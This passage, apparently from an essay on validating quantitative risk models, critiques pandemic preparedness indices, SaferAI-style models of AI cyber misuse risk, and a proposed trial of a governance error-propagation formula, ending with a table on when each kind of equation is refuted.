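| Also corrected for age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

The corrections reverse the sign of the association, so the early conclusion that the index failed is doubtful. But the intervals overlap heavily, and even the last one barely excludes a harmful association, so the reversal is weak evidence that the index succeeded.

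Jang and colleagues used excess mortality, which compares all deaths with the number expected from the 2015 to 2019 trend, to avoid the problem of recording causes of death. In 59 countries, higher index scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but there was little relationship from 2022 to 2024. When they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship weakened and was not statistically significant in most years. They conclude that the index may work better as a sign of broad national capacity than as a predictor among similar countries.

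This conclusion is plausible, but the separate analyses are less precise. If the two groups are about the same size, the smaller samples and narrower range of scores make each margin of error about 1.6 times as wide. The 2021 edition also came out during the pandemic, so this was not a clean test of a prediction made beforehand.

Their data do support the complaint about under-reporting. In emerging economies, median excess mortality was about 10 per cent in 2020 and 2021 even after subtracting official COVID-19 deaths, while in advanced economies it was close to zero. Jang and colleagues attribute the difference to disrupted health care and strained systems, but uncounted COVID-19 deaths would produce the same difference.

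### How developers of AI risk models validate them

Researchers at the organisation SaferAI have developed one of the most detailed multiplicative models of AI risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define risk as

risk = frequency of attempts × probability of success × harm from each success

For deliberate misuse, frequency is the number of attackers multiplied by the number of attempts each makes in a year. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups and the cost per success by 20 per cent each, and the attempts per group and the success rate by 50 per cent each, the expected loss more than triples to about $65 million, although no single term has doubled.

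*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper, applies the method to nine kinds of cyber attack. Experts estimate how each term would change if criminals had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the estimates, taking all its inputs from one expert at a time. This preserves the correlations that the entrant to the Future Fund's contest lost by mixing respondents' answers. The simulation leaves out the possibility that a higher chance of success would attract more attackers.

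Murray and colleagues tested parts of the process. They secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities sent to a cybersecurity expert, and the expert objected to all three. This is some evidence that a reviewer would notice a bad estimate, but it comes from one person. The team also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts estimated higher risks when the benchmark tasks were harder, and their estimates from two similar benchmarks were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. Their estimates were close to those of one group of human experts but differed from those of a second group, and no outcome data exist to show which group was right.

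Murray and colleagues accept that two methods can agree and both be wrong, so they want to record predictions before uplift studies, which are trials that measure how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. If a model predicts ten times the damage but consistent yearly figures show no change, they would treat that as significant evidence against the model and review the estimates and the choice of variables. This is more than most modellers offer, but a review can always keep the formula and change only the numbers. They also don't say what should happen if damage doubles instead.

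One prediction could be tested fairly soon. Once AI models solve nearly all of BountyBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the number of double-extortion ransomware attacks per criminal group should rise enough for security firms to notice. In these attacks, criminals both lock the victim's data and threaten to publish it. However, a rise might have another cause, because AI models, defences and criminals' tactics all change at once.

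Murray and colleagues also quote a formula that Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed in 2025:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

This model is a probability chain, so each of its three probabilities needs testing. Laboratory tests provide evidence about the first, records of how people use AI systems about the second, and incident reports about the third. Suppose analysts put the last probability at 5 per cent and later find that 30 of 200 known cases of misuse caused harm. That is three times as many as expected, but successful attacks are also more likely to become known. To test the 5 per cent estimate fairly, investigators would need to list attempts without knowing their results.

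### What remains when there are no outcomes

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these difficulties. Engineers can check a flood model against records of floods, but the AI catastrophes that risk modellers worry about have not happened, and records of near misses are poor. Even for ordinary cyber attacks, estimates of the damage differ between sources, and databases of software flaws rarely record whether an attacker used AI. Baseline attacks made without AI will also become harder to find as AI spreads.

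Waiting for outcomes would be a poor way to test models of rare disasters. If one model puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 5 per cent, about 73 years would have to pass without one before the evidence favoured the first model by 20 to 1. Individual steps are much easier to test. If the models put a novice's chance of completing one stage of an attack at 30 and 60 per cent, a trial with 20 novices would usually show which estimate is closer.

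Jackson and colleagues suggest using uplift studies as a partial validation, but the trial has to measure the same quantity as the term in the model. If researchers let every participant attempt the second stage, whether or not they completed the first, they measure the success rate among all participants, but the term in the model is the rate among those who completed the first stage. These are likely to be the more skilled participants, so multiplying the two success rates from such a trial would probably underestimate the chance of completing both stages.

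The workshop's other proposals concern the model itself. Modellers could check whether the result depends on poorly known inputs, and whether Shapley values rank the inputs in the same order when different experts supply the estimates. They could also keep a list of assumptions and revise the model when new evidence undermines one. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that passing these checks doesn't guarantee that a model describes real risks. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, likewise call for validated links between laboratory results and real-world risk, and point out that published estimates often leave out dependence between probabilities.

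Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models and having more confidence when they agree. This is sensible if the models rely on different evidence. Otherwise they may all share the same mistake. The two preparedness measures illustrate this risk, because they agreed closely with each other but not with early deaths.

Many current models cover only some of the ways in which harm could occur, so Jackson and colleagues suggest treating the models' results as lower bounds. Total damage above the prediction therefore wouldn't necessarily refute a model, because the excess may have come from a scenario it doesn't cover. Damage well below the prediction would count against the model, as long as the conditions it assumed had come about.

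### A proposed trial of a governance model

Models of AI governance rarely come with an experiment. An exception is Orban (2026), in *Civilizational Metamaterials*, who proposes a formula for how mistakes spread through institutions that use AI:

R = β × (1 − ρ) × (1 − τ) × (1 − γ × ρ × τ)

Here β is the number of later decisions that each decision affects, ρ is the chance that a claim has a secure record of where it came from, and τ is the chance that someone catches an error. The last term, with γ between 0 and 1, adjusts for using both controls together. Errors die out if R is below 1 and multiply if it is above 1. When each decision affects 10 others and claims have no secure records, checks must catch more than 90 per cent of errors to keep R below 1.

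Orban proposes a 12-week trial in 20 government panels that review research grants. The panels would start with ordinary review and switch at different times to a system with source records, structured scoring and random audits. Researchers would plant harmless errors in made-up applications and measure how far they spread. The main outcome is the 95th percentile of that distance. Orban calculates that 20 panels would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent reduction, but that it would take 32 if results within each panel are more alike than he assumes. He writes that people should discard the framework if the predictions fail.

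The trial could show whether the new system limits mistakes, but it would be a weak test of the formula. The panels would get all the controls at once, so the results couldn't show how record-keeping and checking combine. Orban needs four groups to test that: one with neither control, one with only record-keeping, one with only checking, and one with both. He mentions such a comparison, but the trial he describes has only two conditions.

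He also predicts that R will fall below 1 only when both controls are used, and attributes this to γ. But a plain product, with γ = 0, can produce the same pattern. Suppose β is 4 and each control stops 60 per cent of errors. With one control, R is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. With both, R is 4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64 if γ = 0, and 0.41 if γ = 1. If the reductions added up instead, R would fall to zero. All three formulas put R below 1 only with both controls, so a trial with four groups would have to measure the size of R to distinguish them.

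The reasoning behind γ is also doubtful. Orban argues that joint failure is rarer because errors that get past one control are more likely to get past the other. That correlation should make joint failure more common, as in the earlier case of the six safeguards. With the numbers above, two controls that catch exactly the same errors would leave R at 1.6. With four groups, a result well above 0.64 would be evidence against Orban's adjustment for any positive γ.

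### When to drop each kind of equation

The grounds for giving up an equation depend on what its author claims for it.

| Kind of equation | Example | Finding that would justify dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting identity | Impact = population × affluence × technology | No outcome can refute it. It is unsuitable for a particular use if the ratios don't cancel, or if a factor measures something other than its name suggests. |
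| Scoring rule | A ranking of countries by capability × governance | Equally reasonable zero points, weights or formulas give very different rankings, or informed users reject the trade-offs that the rule implies. |
| Causal product model | A prediction that hours saved will be proportional to √(capability × governance) | A rival formula has clearly smaller errors on later data from unbalanced cases, or a precise estimate of the interaction rules out the value that the product implies. |
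| Probability chain | Capability exists × misuse × harm | Over many comparable cases, a step follows the earlier ones much more or less often than the forecaster said. If the chain is meant to give the total risk, frequent harm by other routes also counts against it. |
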